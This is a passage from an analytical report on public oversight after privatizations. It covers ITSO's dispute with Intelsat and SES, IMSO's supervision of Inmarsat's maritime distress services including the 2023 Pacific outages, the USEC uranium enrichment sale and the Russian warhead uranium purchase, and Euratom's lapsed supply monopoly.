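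ITSO had considered asking for a stronger PSA, with a minimum level of funding and perhaps financial penalties. Its new Director General, Renata Brazil-David, recommended in *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026) that ITSO wait until the relationship with SES had matured. Brazil-David pointed out that SES has no pressing reason to reopen a contract that already applies to it. That may be right, but only a cooperative owner is likely to agree to stricter terms, and Intelsat was cooperative too until 2019.

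ITSO's members met in Washington in the autumn of 2026. Télé Satellite et Numérique reported that the Assembly confirmed SES's commitment to support the organization from 2026 to 2028 and looked closely at the company's statements of intent about its public duties, which the United States backed.

### Did users lose out?

There is little evidence on whether Intelsat kept up its public duties after the sale. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from ITSO, which has an interest in showing that its work matters. Its complaints are mostly about money and missing data, not about countries that lost service. ITSO also acknowledges that other satellite operators now offer global coverage, though it says none has made the same commitment to lifeline users. Prices were falling and there were many more suppliers than in 2001, so a country that Intelsat neglected could often have switched to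 another one. This was less true of remote places that cables do not reach.

In October 2024, the satellite Intelsat 33e lost all power, and ITSO reported that every customer on it lost service. But this was a technical failure, and nothing suggests that better oversight would have prevented it. ITSO's training program for member states is a clearer loss, though a much smaller one. It had trained more than 2,700 people since 2010 but held no events in 2025, which ITSO attributes to internal constraints.

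Intelsat's public duties may soon be tested again. France pressed for continued coverage of its overseas territories at the 2026 Assembly. Belzamine reports in *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale* that France is worried about what will happen after December 2026 to Intelsat 18, a satellite these territories rely on.

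## What oversight survived the privatization of Inmarsat?

Inmarsat's members turned their satellite business into a company in April 1999, about two years before Intelsat's members did the same. Both groups left behind a body to oversee the new company. Intelsat cut off funding and information to its overseer, ITSO, but Inmarsat's overseer, IMSO, has so far avoided such trouble. The two bodies have similar designs, so comparing them may help show what makes this kind of oversight last.

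Inmarsat began as a ship safety project in 1973, when the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, decided to set up a satellite system for ships. It started operating from London in 1982, according to IMSO. In 1988 governments added its distress services to the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), an international treaty.

### Why did the members give up the satellites?

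As at Intelsat, each member state named a telecommunications company to invest in the organization and help govern it. This worked well for ten years because Inmarsat was the only global provider of mobile satellite communications. Its head, Olof Lundberg, first called for structural changes in late 1989, and formal talks began in 1991, according to *The Privatization of Inmarsat* (1998) by David Sagar, who was a senior attorney at Inmarsat.

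The main problem was raising money. By 1993 Iridium, Globalstar and other private ventures were planning handheld satellite phones, and Inmarsat wanted to build its own. Its rules required every investor to contribute in proportion to its share, and some refused. Investors could be liable for more than they had invested if the project failed, and some served mainly ships and had little interest in phones for use on land. The rules also barred outside capital. Inmarsat therefore moved the project into a separate company, ICO, which would compete with it for some customers. In early 1996 Inmarsat rejected a satellite navigation service, again because many investors would not pay.

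The members considered four structures and eventually chose an ordinary company under national law, with a small intergovernmental body to oversee its public duties. Two of the alternatives would have kept the organization and either put new services in a subsidiary or reformed its finances and management. The third was a public corporation created by treaty, but lawyers doubted that courts in every country would recognize a limit on investors' liability that existed only in a treaty.

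Rich countries that had privatized their own telephone companies wanted to privatize Inmarsat fully. The United States had pushed for privatization since at least 1993, according to Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Inmarsat Privatization* (1999). The ORBIT Act came too late to cause the decision, but during the talks Congress was considering a forerunner that also covered Inmarsat. Many smaller investors preferred to keep the intergovernmental organization, and some feared that a company seeking profit would stop serving their countries. Talks stalled for six months in 1997, partly over whether the new company should have to sell shares to the public. But Sagar reports that nobody ever challenged continuing distress services for ships.

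The members approved the plan in 1998, and the split took effect on 15 April 1999. Here too the transfer went ahead before ratification was complete, as the treaty amendments did not formally enter into force until 31 July 2001. The old investors received shares in a holding company under English law. Those that ran ground stations also received a five-year guarantee of existing services at steadily falling prices, and would not have agreed to the split without it.

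### What did the company still owe?

The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) is the international system for calling for help at sea and warning ships of danger. Cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage or more and passenger ships on international voyages must carry approved equipment for it, according to IMSO's *Oversight of the GMDSS*. Ships beyond the range of land-based radio depend mostly on satellites. Inmarsat's main distress service, Inmarsat C, passes a crew's alert by satellite to a rescue coordination center, and the ship's terminal repeats the alert until the center acknowledges it. The satellites also carry weather forecasts and navigational warnings to ships.

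IMO sets the standards for these services, which must be available 99.9% of the time. That allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. If a satellite fails, the provider must restore distress services within an hour. Ships pay nothing to send a distress alert.

The 1999 PSA bound the company by contract to provide these services. IMSO's *French Text of the Public Services Agreement* (2024) lists four further duties: to serve users without discrimination, to act only for peaceful purposes, to try to serve every area that needs mobile satellite communications, and to compete fairly. IMSO could ask an English court to order the company to meet most of its obligations. The company had to pay IMSO £300,000 a year at first, plus £100,000 for a fund to enforce the agreement.

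IMSO also received a special share in the holding company, with vetoes that ordinary shareholders did not have. Francis Lyall, the critic of Intelsat's privatization, explains in *The Protection of the Public Interest* (2004) that IMSO could block changes to the public duties in the company's founding documents and stop the company from voluntarily closing down. Lyall thought these vetoes would matter more once the old owners, who were close to IMSO's member governments, had sold their shares to ordinary investors.

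However, the company could end the 1999 agreement once IMO allowed competing systems to meet the distress requirements. Canada argued in 2003 that IMO would first have to determine that the competitors were actually meeting them. Even on Canada's reading, competition could have ended IMSO's oversight of Inmarsat.

### How did IMSO come to oversee Inmarsat's rivals?

In November 1999, IMO adopted criteria for providers of distress services other than Inmarsat. Lyall worried that newcomers would take some of Inmarsat's revenue without sharing its duty to serve remote areas. In 2002, Denmark proposed letting IMSO oversee any provider willing to accept its supervision.

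Members discussed extending IMSO's mandate to other providers in January 2003 (IMSO 2003). IMO's representative said that every provider needed the same oversight as Inmarsat. The United States opposed this, arguing that extra fees and bureaucracy could deter new providers and so weaken the distress system. Lyall considered the cost minimal and suspected that some of the opposition came from fear of standards that would reduce profits.

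IMO's view largely prevailed. The members last amended IMSO's convention in 2008, and IMSO now oversees every satellite system that IMO recognizes for GMDSS. Maritime Professional's *IMSO Starts the Evaluation of Iridium* reports that in November 2014 IMO's safety committee asked IMSO to evaluate Iridium, an American company. The application came from the United States, according to IMSO's *Recognition of Iridium mobile satellite system as GMDSS service provider* (2015). The United States had opposed IMSO's expansion, but Iridium entered the distress market through IMSO, and the fees did not deter it.

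IMO has since recognized Iridium and China's BeiDou. BeiDou needs a Letter of Compliance from IMSO before it can begin service. It still lacked one at the end of 2025 because of unresolved implementation issues, according to IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026). IMSO also audits a separate system that governments use to track ships over long distances.

IMSO's oversight of Inmarsat has meanwhile narrowed. On 9 September 2025, IMSO and two Inmarsat companies replaced the 1999 PSA with one that closely follows IMSO's standard text for all providers, the *Reference Public Services Agreement*. The section on public service obligations in the new *Public Services Agreement* (2025) covers only GMDSS. It no longer lists the duty to try to serve all areas in need, or the duties on discrimination, peaceful purposes and competition. The convention had already stopped mentioning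 aeronautical communications after privatization, and the UN's civil aviation agency had to negotiate a new cooperation agreement with IMSO to fill the gap.

### What can IMSO do if a company falls short?

Under the 2025 agreement, IMSO first tries to settle a problem informally and then sends the company a warning letter. If that fails, it issues a Letter of Non-compliance with a deadline and sends a copy to the head of IMO. If the company misses the deadline, IMSO must advise IMO whether to keep recognizing the service, perhaps with conditions, or to suspend or withdraw recognition. IMSO can't impose fines, and IMO makes the final decision on recognition.

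The company must give three years' notice before changing or ending a recognized service and five years' notice before leaving GMDSS. Either step also needs IMSO's written confirmation and IMO's endorsement. Disputes can go to arbitration in London, and the company pays the costs, including whatever part of IMSO's legal fees the arbitrator considers reasonable. This commitment replaces an enforcement fund that still held £100,000 at the end of 2024 and was gone a year later. It is more generous than a fixed sum, but it may not help much during a long case if IMSO has to pay its lawyers first. IMSO's GMDSS reserve was only £30,000 at the end of 2025.

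It is unclear whether IMSO still holds its special share. The 2025 agreement does not mention one, but it requires IMSO's written consent before the Inmarsat companies change certain articles of association, including Articles 22 and 23 of the holding company. Lyall located the special share in Articles 21 to 25 of an earlier Inmarsat holding company, so the share may survive, though the two companies have different names and may number their articles differently. Even if it does not, IMSO keeps a contractual veto over changes to those articles, but it has no veto over the sale of the company. Viasat, an American satellite operator, bought Inmarsat in May 2023 and told IMSO that the PSA would continue, but Viasat is not a party to the 2025 agreement.

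### What happened when the service failed?

Inmarsat's Pacific satellite failed twice in 2023, offering a rare view of the oversight at work. The first outage began on 16 April. Inmarsat said in a notice, *I-4 F1 update*, that it had successfully moved its maritime safety services to a backup satellite. But IMSO's *Analysis and assessment of the GMDSS performance of Inmarsat Global Limited* (2024) reports that parts of the Pacific had no distress service until 05:21 the next morning, and that safety broadcasts suffered delays until the evening of 18 April. IMSO learned from a member state, not from Inmarsat, that one area was receiving no broadcasts. Inmarsat said that no ship had sent a distress call during the outage.

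On 31 August the same satellite stopped carrying signals from ships to shore. Most of the region lost Inmarsat C distress service for 3 hours and 26 minutes. IMSO had monitored an exercise for this region in June, between the two failures, but the second recovery still took more than three times as long as the rules allow.

Both outages broke the one-hour rule. IMSO nevertheless found that Inmarsat had met the 99.9% availability standard, with 99.91% in the Pacific. This figure appears to weight each interruption by the share of the region it affected:

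- April, first stage: 84% of 2 hours 14 minutes
- April, second stage: 76% of 3 hours 38 minutes
- August: 84% of 3 hours 26 minutes

Together these come to about 7.5 hours, within the 8.8 allowed. But the August count starts when the satellite failed, while the April count seems to start at 23:08, when Inmarsat decided to move the distress services. Inmarsat's notice dates the April outage from 21:14, though the distress services may have kept working until 23:08. If they stopped at 21:14, the total is about 9.1 hours, and Inmarsat narrowly missed the standard.

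In October 2023, IMSO's Director General wrote to Inmarsat about the breaches. The company retrained its operators, revised its procedures and began testing the backup system every month. IMSO took part in a detailed exercise in London and inspected a backup ground station in Italy. IMSO's oversight did not prevent the second failure, but IMSO publicly recorded both failures and followed up on the repairs. Inmarsat and Iridium met all GMDSS requirements in 2025, according to Bureau Veritas, a ship classification company. In December 2025, IMSO required Iridium, and later Inmarsat, to show that distress calls still work from terminals restricted for commercial or regulatory reasons.

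### Why has IMSO fared better than ITSO?

| | ITSO | IMSO |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | One company pays an amount it negotiates with ITSO | Member states approve the GMDSS budget, and a formula divides it among providers |
| Information | Intelsat withheld data, and ITSO could not fully assess its performance in 2025 | Providers must report outages within 24 hours and hold drills with IMSO present |
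| Legal anchor | The US and UK may license certain frequencies only to a company with a PSA | IMO can withdraw the recognition a provider needs to serve GMDSS |
| Firms overseen | Intelsat, now part of SES | Inmarsat and Iridium, with BeiDou waiting |
| Visibility of failure | Neglect of a poor country can be gradual and hard to prove | An outage has a start and an end, and users can notice it |

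IMSO spent about £943,000 on GMDSS oversight in 2025, roughly what SES now pays ITSO each year. But IMSO's funding is more predictable than ITSO's, because the providers do not set the total. In 2025 IMSO collected more from them than it needed and credited them with about £361,000.

The link to shipping law probably matters most. SOLAS obliges ships to carry distress equipment, which makes recognition as a GMDSS provider commercially valuable. Iridium and BeiDou both went through IMSO's assessment to get it, although Lyall thought in 2004 that new satellite companies had little interest in maritime safety. By contrast, ITSO says that no other operator has made Intelsat's commitment to poorly connected countries. ITSO's duties mostly add costs, whereas accepting GMDSS duties lets a satellite company enter a market.

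IMSO also benefits from having a task that is easy to measure. ITSO has to judge whether a company is serving its poorer customers adequately, which requires data that the company would rather keep private. IMSO can compare an outage with a one-hour limit, and coastal authorities and ships can report problems that the company leaves out. However, the new agreement makes warning letters and Letters of Non-compliance confidential. IMSO must still report to IMO every year, but a company that quickly fixes a problem might avoid some of the publicity that followed the 2023 outages.

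It is harder to tell whether the number of firms matters. With two providers, IMSO would keep some of its GMDSS income if one refused to pay, and ships would have an alternative if IMO withdrew recognition from one. But IMSO apparently had no serious funding dispute in the many years when Inmarsat was its only distress provider. This is weak evidence that relying on a single payer is safe, because ITSO also went 18 years before Intelsat cut its funding.

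Lyall was right to worry more about Intelsat than about Inmarsat, though not entirely for the reasons Lyall gave. Lyall expected commercial interests to push to abolish ITSO after its first twelve years, but the members kept it and the company later stopped cooperating.

IMSO has the better record, but it also has a smaller task, since Inmarsat's broader public duties have largely dropped out of its contract. IMSO has not yet faced a company determined to resist it. Its strongest sanction, the withdrawal of Inmarsat's recognition by IMO, would be disruptive because all 21 of the world's maritime warning areas broadcast through Inmarsat and many ships would presumably need new equipment. Inmarsat also has not gone through a bankruptcy like Intelsat's. If it became insolvent and nobody took over its distress services, IMSO could end the agreement immediately and rely on the remaining providers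 for its GMDSS budget, but it could not keep Inmarsat's satellites running.

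## What followed when the United States sold its uranium enrichment business?

Many governments had to agree before Intelsat and Inmarsat could become companies, but the United States alone owned its uranium enrichment business, which it sold in July 1998. The sale also gave private owners control of a program to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. This meant that a company that answered to shareholders was running a major effort against nuclear proliferation, even though the program could reduce its profits.

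Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to 3–5% for most power stations or over 90% for bombs. It is strategic because the same technology can make either product. The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units (SWU), which power companies pay for separately from the uranium.

### From government plants to a listed company

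The Atomic Energy Commission built plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, in the 1950s for the weapons program. In the 1960s the plants switched to enriching uranium for reactor fuel. Both used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a long series of filters and uses a lot of electricity. Centrifuges, which spin the gas in cylinders at high speed, use far less.

Government Executive's *Meltdown* traces the idea of a sale to 1969, when President Nixon asked the Atomic Energy Commission to run enrichment more like a commercial enterprise. Foreign competitors entered the market in the 1970s, but Congress did not create the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) until 1992. USEC, a government corporation, took over the business from the Energy Department in July 1993 and paid the Treasury $120 million in dividends in both 1995 and 1996.

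The USEC Privatization Act of 1996 let the corporation's board sell the business if the Treasury approved. According to the United States Code's *United States Enrichment Corporation Privatization* (2014), the sale had to provide for the company's long-term viability and the continued operation of both plants. It also had to protect reliable and economical domestic uranium mining, enrichment and conversion (turning mined uranium into the compound that enrichment plants use). These aims took priority over maximizing proceeds. For three years, no investor could hold more than 10% of the votes. The government kept the cost of cleaning up contamination from before July 1993 and remained responsible to customers for the contracts it transferred to the company.

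These tests required officials to forecast the company's future, and their forecasts were poor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to judge whether domestic enrichment would stay reliable and economical, and it relied on USEC's investment-grade credit rating, which the company lost about eighteen months after the sale.

The board could sell USEC to another company or offer shares to the public. Thomas Neff reports in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that corporate bids exceeded $1.8 billion, while the shares raised $1.425 billion. To close the gap, USEC borrowed $500 million and paid it to the Treasury, which left the new company with about $40 million a year in interest. Its managers had a personal stake in the choice, because a corporate buyer could have replaced them. The board's chairman waived an ethics rule so that the chief executive, William Timbers, could take part in the debate.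 After the sale, Timbers's salary rose from $325,000 to $600,000.

It is hard to say whether taxpayers got a good price. Richard Falkenrath's *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (1996) cites a GAO estimate that USEC was worth $2.8 to $3.5 billion in government hands but would bring in only $1.7 to $2.2 billion if sold. Most of the difference came from the discount rate, which determines how much future income is worth today. Suppose a hypothetical business earns $100 million a year for 20 years. That income is worth about $1.15 billion today at a discount rate of 6%, close to what a government might pay to borrow, but about $750 million at the 12% a private investor might demand.

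The lower rate makes public ownership look better partly because it leaves out the risk to taxpayers that the income will never arrive. Much of USEC's expected income did not arrive. GAO reported that gross profit fell from $523 million in fiscal 1995 to $234 million in fiscal 2000. The shares, sold at $14.25, had dropped to $3.50 by March 2000. Investors probably paid too much for the company, even though it came with electricity at less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and a large stock of government uranium.

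### An agent with a reason to buy less

In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years. Russia would first dilute it to reactor grade. Neff, a physicist at MIT, had proposed the program, which became known as Megatons to Megawatts, to both governments in October 1991. Russia expected about $12 billion, with $8 billion for the enrichment work in the fuel and $4 billion for the natural uranium. As the government's executive agent, USEC bought the fuel and resold it to power companies, so taxpayers were supposed to pay nothing.

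Falkenrath identified the conflict of interest two years before the sale. With cheap government electricity, USEC could produce one SWU for about $60, but the United States had agreed to pay Russia $82. World demand was flat, so each Russian SWU displaced one of USEC's own and cost it $22 in profit. At the 5.5 million SWU a year planned from 1999, USEC would lose $121 million in annual profit. It would also be sending hard currency to a competitor, since Russia sold enrichment services too.

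This calculation depends heavily on the price of power. Neff estimates that diffusion took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so electricity at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour cost $50 per SWU, and each additional cent added $25. One extra cent would have eliminated the $22 advantage. USEC ran its plants mostly when power was cheap, and replacing all the Russian material would have meant also buying expensive summer power. Neff had been more pessimistic in 1998, estimating in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* that USEC's profits would triple if the Russian purchase collapsed. By 2001 power prices had risen sharply, and Neff rejected USEC's claim that it could make the SWU for less than it paid Russia.

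USEC had put its own business first even before the sale. In July 1996, Russia offered to supply fuel from 18 tons of weapons uranium the following year. USEC agreed to take only 12 and did not tell officials in Washington about the larger offer. Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, described a secret agreement over such an offer in testimony printed in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). He said USEC made a payment that could "only be interpreted as hush money".

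USEC acted like a business even while the government owned it, as Congress had told it to. But a government can order its own corporation to accept lower profits, and Falkenrath thought this was a strong reason not to sell. He added that public ownership would help only if officials watched USEC more closely than they had in 1994 and 1995.

### How the sale endangered the purchase

A 1996 change in the law had made Russia responsible for selling the natural uranium in the fuel. USEC paid for the enrichment work and returned an equivalent amount of natural uranium. In June 1998, three Western companies provisionally agreed to buy this uranium from Russia.

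However, the Energy Department had just given USEC about 43 million pounds of uranium from its own stocks, bringing the total since 1993 to about 73 million. This made USEC more valuable to investors. When USEC disclosed in its share prospectus how much uranium it held and how quickly it planned to sell it, analysts cut their price forecasts by up to 40%, and the three companies told Russia that the agreement would have to change. In the Arms Control Association article, Neff writes that officials had known of the danger since May but that those in charge of the sale refused to delay it.

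On 2 September 1998, five weeks after the sale, President Yeltsin told Clinton that he was about to announce the end of the whole purchase. Clinton persuaded him to wait. Congress then provided $325 million, about a sixth of what the Treasury had just received for USEC, to buy the unsold uranium from 1997 and 1998. The Energy Department agreed to keep 58 million pounds of uranium off the market for ten years.

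Privatization made this crisis worse but did not start it. American and European trade restrictions already limited Russia's uranium sales, and Russia had halted deliveries for much of 1997 because it could not sell the material. GAO's figures show that deliveries were also behind schedule before the sale:

| Year | Weapons uranium due (metric tons) | Weapons uranium diluted (metric tons) | USEC's payments for enrichment |
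|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |

Russia diluted about 79% of the amount due from 1995 to 1997 and about 80% in 1998 and 1999. By this measure, the purchase went no worse under a private agent, although it might have ended in 1998 without the $325 million.

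### The threat to withdraw

In autumn 1999, USEC considered resigning as executive agent unless the government paid it $200 million over two years. Market prices for enrichment had fallen below the fixed price it paid Russia. USEC calculated that its profit on the Russian material through 2001 would be more than $300 million lower than it had expected at the time of the sale.

Timbers later told the House Committee on Commerce that USEC paid more for the Russian material than it could sell it for. GAO found that USEC was not losing money on these purchases. Both claims have some basis, because USEC was selling under both old and new contracts. Richard Miller, a union analyst, testified that USEC paid about $88 per SWU, including shipping, while new contracts brought in $80 to $85. But contracts inherited from the Energy Department paid as much as $125, and the average was about $110. USEC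 was asking to be compensated for a profit that was shrinking as the old contracts ran out.

Neff adds that taxpayers had been helping USEC. The government had paid Russia $260 million in advance, and Russia repaid part of this through lower prices. USEC, by then private, received $98 million of these discounts in 1998 and 1999 and asked for help just as the discounts ended.

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied that USEC's data did not justify the request and that its true need might be zero. Officials interviewed other companies that might replace it. In December USEC decided to stay in the program without the money, saying it would lose more in the long run by leaving. This suggests that the role was still valuable to the company, as the Energy Department had argued.

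### What did the oversight committee do?

Clinton had created the Enrichment Oversight Committee in May 1998 to oversee USEC, the privatized company. An official from the National Security Council chaired it, and about a dozen agencies took part. Clinton's order, reprinted in the United States Code, required the committee to meet at least quarterly, monitor USEC's price negotiations with Russia and collect confidential data on the company's costs. It also had to establish procedures for choosing an agent other than USEC.

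In December 2000, GAO reported that the committee mostly met when a problem arose, and that officials could produce no minutes. The committee had no procedures for replacing USEC when the company threatened to leave, and it still had none a year later. A National Security Council official told GAO that a plan was unnecessary because USEC was unlikely to resign, even though USEC had recently considered resigning.

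The committee also had trouble getting information. An Energy Department official said the department could not properly check the $200 million request because it relied on USEC for the figures. USEC answered that it had supplied everything the committee asked for.

The committee's reports for 1998 and 1999 found no material harm to the domestic uranium industry, but GAO could not tell what analysis supported that finding. The committee reversed its conclusion in August 2000. By then, US uranium production had fallen 23% in four years. The country's only conversion plant had processed 25% less uranium in 1999 than in 1998, partly because customers could buy already converted uranium from USEC's stockpile.

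The Energy Department thought GAO was too concerned with procedure. If USEC had resigned in December 1999, it would have had to keep buying through the end of 2000, which would have given officials a year to find a replacement. GAO replied that officials would also need a plan if USEC suddenly became unable to do the job. That seems right, since a company in financial trouble may not be able to honor a notice period. Still, the government was in a stronger position than ITSO was with Intelsat, because it could appoint another agent without USEC's consent.

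### USEC's defense, and the end of the purchase

Timbers told the House Committee on Commerce in April 2000 that USEC had bought fuel equivalent to more than 3,200 warheads and was ahead of the 1993 schedule. This is consistent with GAO's finding that deliveries were late. The original contract called for 50 tons of weapons uranium by the end of 1999, and later amendments raised this to 94. Russia had diluted about 75 tons, which was more than the original target but less than the amended one.

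USEC also argued that somebody had to pay Russia. Its spokesman, Charles Yulish, told Government Executive that the government had chosen a commercial agent instead of spending $8 billion of taxpayers' money. Timbers said a company had a duty to its shareholders, and Washington had made this duty harder to meet by restricting layoffs and plant closures. These are fair points. Falkenrath, a critic of the arrangement, blamed the officials who chose USEC as agent, rather than USEC for acting on its incentives.

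The next dispute was about the price USEC would pay Russia after 2001. USEC proposed a three-year average of market prices, less 12% or 13%. Neff calculated that under this formula USEC would pay about $73 per SWU in 2001 and could resell at $105. He feared that Russia would eventually abandon such a poor bargain, and recommended appointing a second agent to compete with USEC.

The US government kept USEC as its only agent, and in 2002 it and the Russian government approved new market-based terms. The critics were right about the conflict of interest but too pessimistic about the result. The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013, completing the full 500 tons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads.

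Both governments wanted the program to succeed, and they repeatedly stepped in when the commercial arrangement failed. The $325 million rescue kept the program going in 1998. When a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia stopped shipments in May 2000, Clinton issued an order to protect the payments and uranium from seizure. The program's success therefore does not show that a private agent could have managed it alone.

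### How the plants closed

USEC had promised the Treasury to keep both plants open until January 2005, but one of the agreement's exceptions allowed it to close a plant if its credit rating fell below investment grade. On 3 February 2000, USEC forecast lower earnings, halved its dividend and said it would buy back another 20 million shares. Standard & Poor's cut the rating below investment grade the next day. In June USEC announced that it would close Portsmouth, and enrichment there ended in May 2001.

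Miller accused USEC of engineering the downgrade. A Morgan Stanley analyst had written that heavy share buybacks could cause one, which would free USEC to shut a plant and save $100 million a year. But the note came out on the day of the downgrade, and Miller's claim that the bank had privately given USEC this advice earlier does not prove that USEC followed it. USEC's weak earnings might have caused the downgrade anyway. Either way, the agreement was badly designed, because a downgrade released USEC from its promise and USEC could affect its own credit rating. The Energy Department then announced it would spend $630 million, partly to keep Portsmouth ready for a possible restart.

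The closure would have mattered less if USEC had owned a modern replacement plant. At the time of the sale, USEC planned to enrich uranium with AVLIS, a laser technology on which the Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion. Rival bidders doubted that AVLIS would work commercially. Board transcripts quoted in the House Committee on Commerce hearing show that the directors obtained no new independent review, although Timbers said there had been six since 1994. At least one director favored the share offering because it would fund AVLIS. USEC abandoned the technology in June 1999, less than a year after the sale.

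USEC then tried another laser process, called SILEX, and dropped it in 2003. It turned next to large centrifuges at the Portsmouth site, but the Energy Department never granted the $2 billion loan guarantee USEC wanted. Paducah, by then more than 60 years old, stopped enriching uranium in May 2013. With the Russian purchase ending the same year and about $530 million of debt due in October 2014, USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

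### The return of public money

Centrus began mainly as a trader, selling enriched uranium made by others, much of it from Russia. The only commercial enrichment plant left in the United States belonged to Urenco, a European company with partly state-owned shareholders. Some defense work, such as fueling the reactors that make tritium for nuclear weapons, requires enriched uranium of American origin, so the government had to draw on existing stocks.

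Russia was still supplying roughly a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This was new commercial production rather than uranium from warheads, but the earlier warhead program had helped get American power companies used to buying from Russia. In May 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, allowing waivers until the end of 2027. The ban released about $2.7 billion that Congress had set aside to rebuild domestic supply.

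In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $900 million each to a Centrus subsidiary, the French company Orano, and the American start-up General Matter. Centrus had already begun producing small amounts of more highly enriched fuel for advanced reactors at Portsmouth in 2023, under a government contract. General Matter plans to build at Paducah. Representative Ted Strickland, whose Ohio district included the Portsmouth plant, had suggested in 2000 that the government take back ownership of the industry. The government chose to subsidize private companies instead, giving up the hope that enrichment could do without public money.

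### How much did privatization cause?

Portsmouth would probably have closed under any owner. Falkenrath wrote in 1996 that people had long considered it inevitable that one of the two plants would shut. The plants could produce 19.2 million SWU a year between them but were making only 14 to 15 million, and the largest Russian deliveries had not yet begun. By 2000, Russian material supplied about half of USEC's sales. A state-owned USEC would have faced the same imports, competitors and power bills, so it could have kept both plants open longer only by losing money.

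The enrichment technology was also out of date before the sale. In 1985 the Energy Department abandoned a partly built centrifuge plant at Portsmouth to concentrate on AVLIS, a laser enrichment method. Weak demand later made any new plant harder to finance, especially after the 2011 Fukushima accident led Japan and Germany to shut down reactors.

Privatization is more clearly to blame for the flood of stockpiled uranium in 1998 and the dispute over the $200 million. It also left USEC paying interest and dividends, which Neff estimated in 2001 at about $80 million a year, at a time when the company needed to invest in new technology.

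It is hard to know whether a public owner would have built a modern plant. A draft study from 1994, which Miller quoted to the House Committee on Commerce, found that an AVLIS plant would take at least 12 years to recover its costs, and usually 16 to 18. A government can wait that long more easily than a company with a junk credit rating. But the government had already worked on AVLIS for more than a decade without getting a commercial plant. When USEC later needed help to build centrifuges, the Energy Department withheld the loan guarantee.

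## How did Euratom's supply monopoly fade while its treaty stayed in force?

The United States gave up its enrichment business through a law and a sale. The six European states that created Euratom's monopoly over nuclear fuel in 1957 let it lapse in practice without formally giving it up. The Euratom Supply Agency still used its powers in the 1990s to keep out cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, and in 2025 the European Commission announced that it would use them against Russian fuel.

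### What the treaty promised, and to whom

Article 52 gave the agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts and a right of option, which is a first claim on nuclear material produced in the member states. The exclusive right covers material from anywhere, and Article 64 in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) explicitly applies it to imports. The agency was supposed to collect orders from users and offers from producers, match them, and ration the material if there was too little.

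France wanted this monopoly more than any other country did. It argued that a single buyer would give everyone fair access to fuel and make it easier to check how they used it. Deschamps writes in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* that France's main aims were to stop Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry and to get plenty of cheap material for its own plants. In December 1956 France asked for preferential supplies for ten years, which would have been an exception to the equal access it argued for.

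West Germany opposed the supply monopoly. A European Parliament working paper completed in 2001, *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty*, attributes the opposition to German industry and to Economics Minister Ludwig Erhard and Nuclear Affairs Minister Franz Josef Strauss, who preferred a freer market. To break the deadlock, France accepted that a state could buy elsewhere if Euratom supplied too little, charged too much or offered worse terms than the world market.

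The monopoly also rested on a fear of uranium scarcity that was already fading. By 1956 many people expected a world surplus. In late 1957, before the treaty took effect, Germany made its own supply agreements with the United States and Canada. France and Italy soon made agreements with the United States too.

### A monopoly that mostly signed other people's contracts

On 5 May 1960, before the agency opened on 1 June, Euratom adopted rules that allowed a "simplified procedure" whenever uranium was plentiful. Users and producers of natural uranium could negotiate and sign contracts themselves and then send them to the agency. If the agency did not object within eight days, the contract counted as its own. In 1975, after the oil crisis, new rules required the agency to sign each contract within ten working days, but buyers and sellers still settled the terms.

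Enriched uranium came almost entirely from the United States, which at first sold it only through agreements between governments. This made Euratom's supply agency useful as an intermediary, but a 1964 American law allowed other kinds of contract and made the agency less necessary.

By 2001, according to the European Parliament study, little of the original design was in use:

| What the treaty provided for | What happened |
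|---|---|
| A first claim on material produced in member states | The agency apparently never used it directly |
| An exclusive right to conclude supply contracts | Companies negotiated and the agency signed |
| Power to set prices in some circumstances | The agency never used it |
| Commercial and emergency stocks | Neither the agency nor the Commission built any |

### Did the powers expire in 1964?

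Article 76 of the treaty required the Council, where the member governments meet, either to confirm the supply chapter seven years after the treaty took effect or to adopt new provisions. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council did neither.

France concluded that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy authority bought 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from a German research site and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and sold enriched uranium to Italy, all without going through the agency. The Commission took France to the Court of Justice in 1971.

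In *Case 7/71* (1971), France and the Commission disputed whether disuse can end a legal power. France argued that the Council's silence could not count as confirmation, because that would make the confirmation procedure pointless. It added that the other members applied the chapter only as a formality, and that the Commission had stopped matching supply with demand. The Commission replied that the power to object within eight days was still a power, because a contract made without this step was void.

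The Court sided with the Commission on the main point. It held that nobody may presume that treaty provisions have lapsed, and that states which transfer powers to a permanent community can take them back only if the treaty expressly allows it. The agency's powers remained mandatory even if a surplus of uranium made them less necessary. The chapter would stay in force "on a temporary basis" until the Council decided otherwise. The Council still had not decided when the European Parliament study appeared three decades later.

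Some legal scholars cited in that study thought the Court too rigid. They argued that a treaty may work badly because its members deliberately chose not to commit themselves further, and that judges should not supply a commitment the members withheld. That fairly describes how Euratom's members behaved. But the Court had a good practical reason for its ruling. If the chapter had lapsed without a replacement, a common policy that the treaty required would have had no rules.

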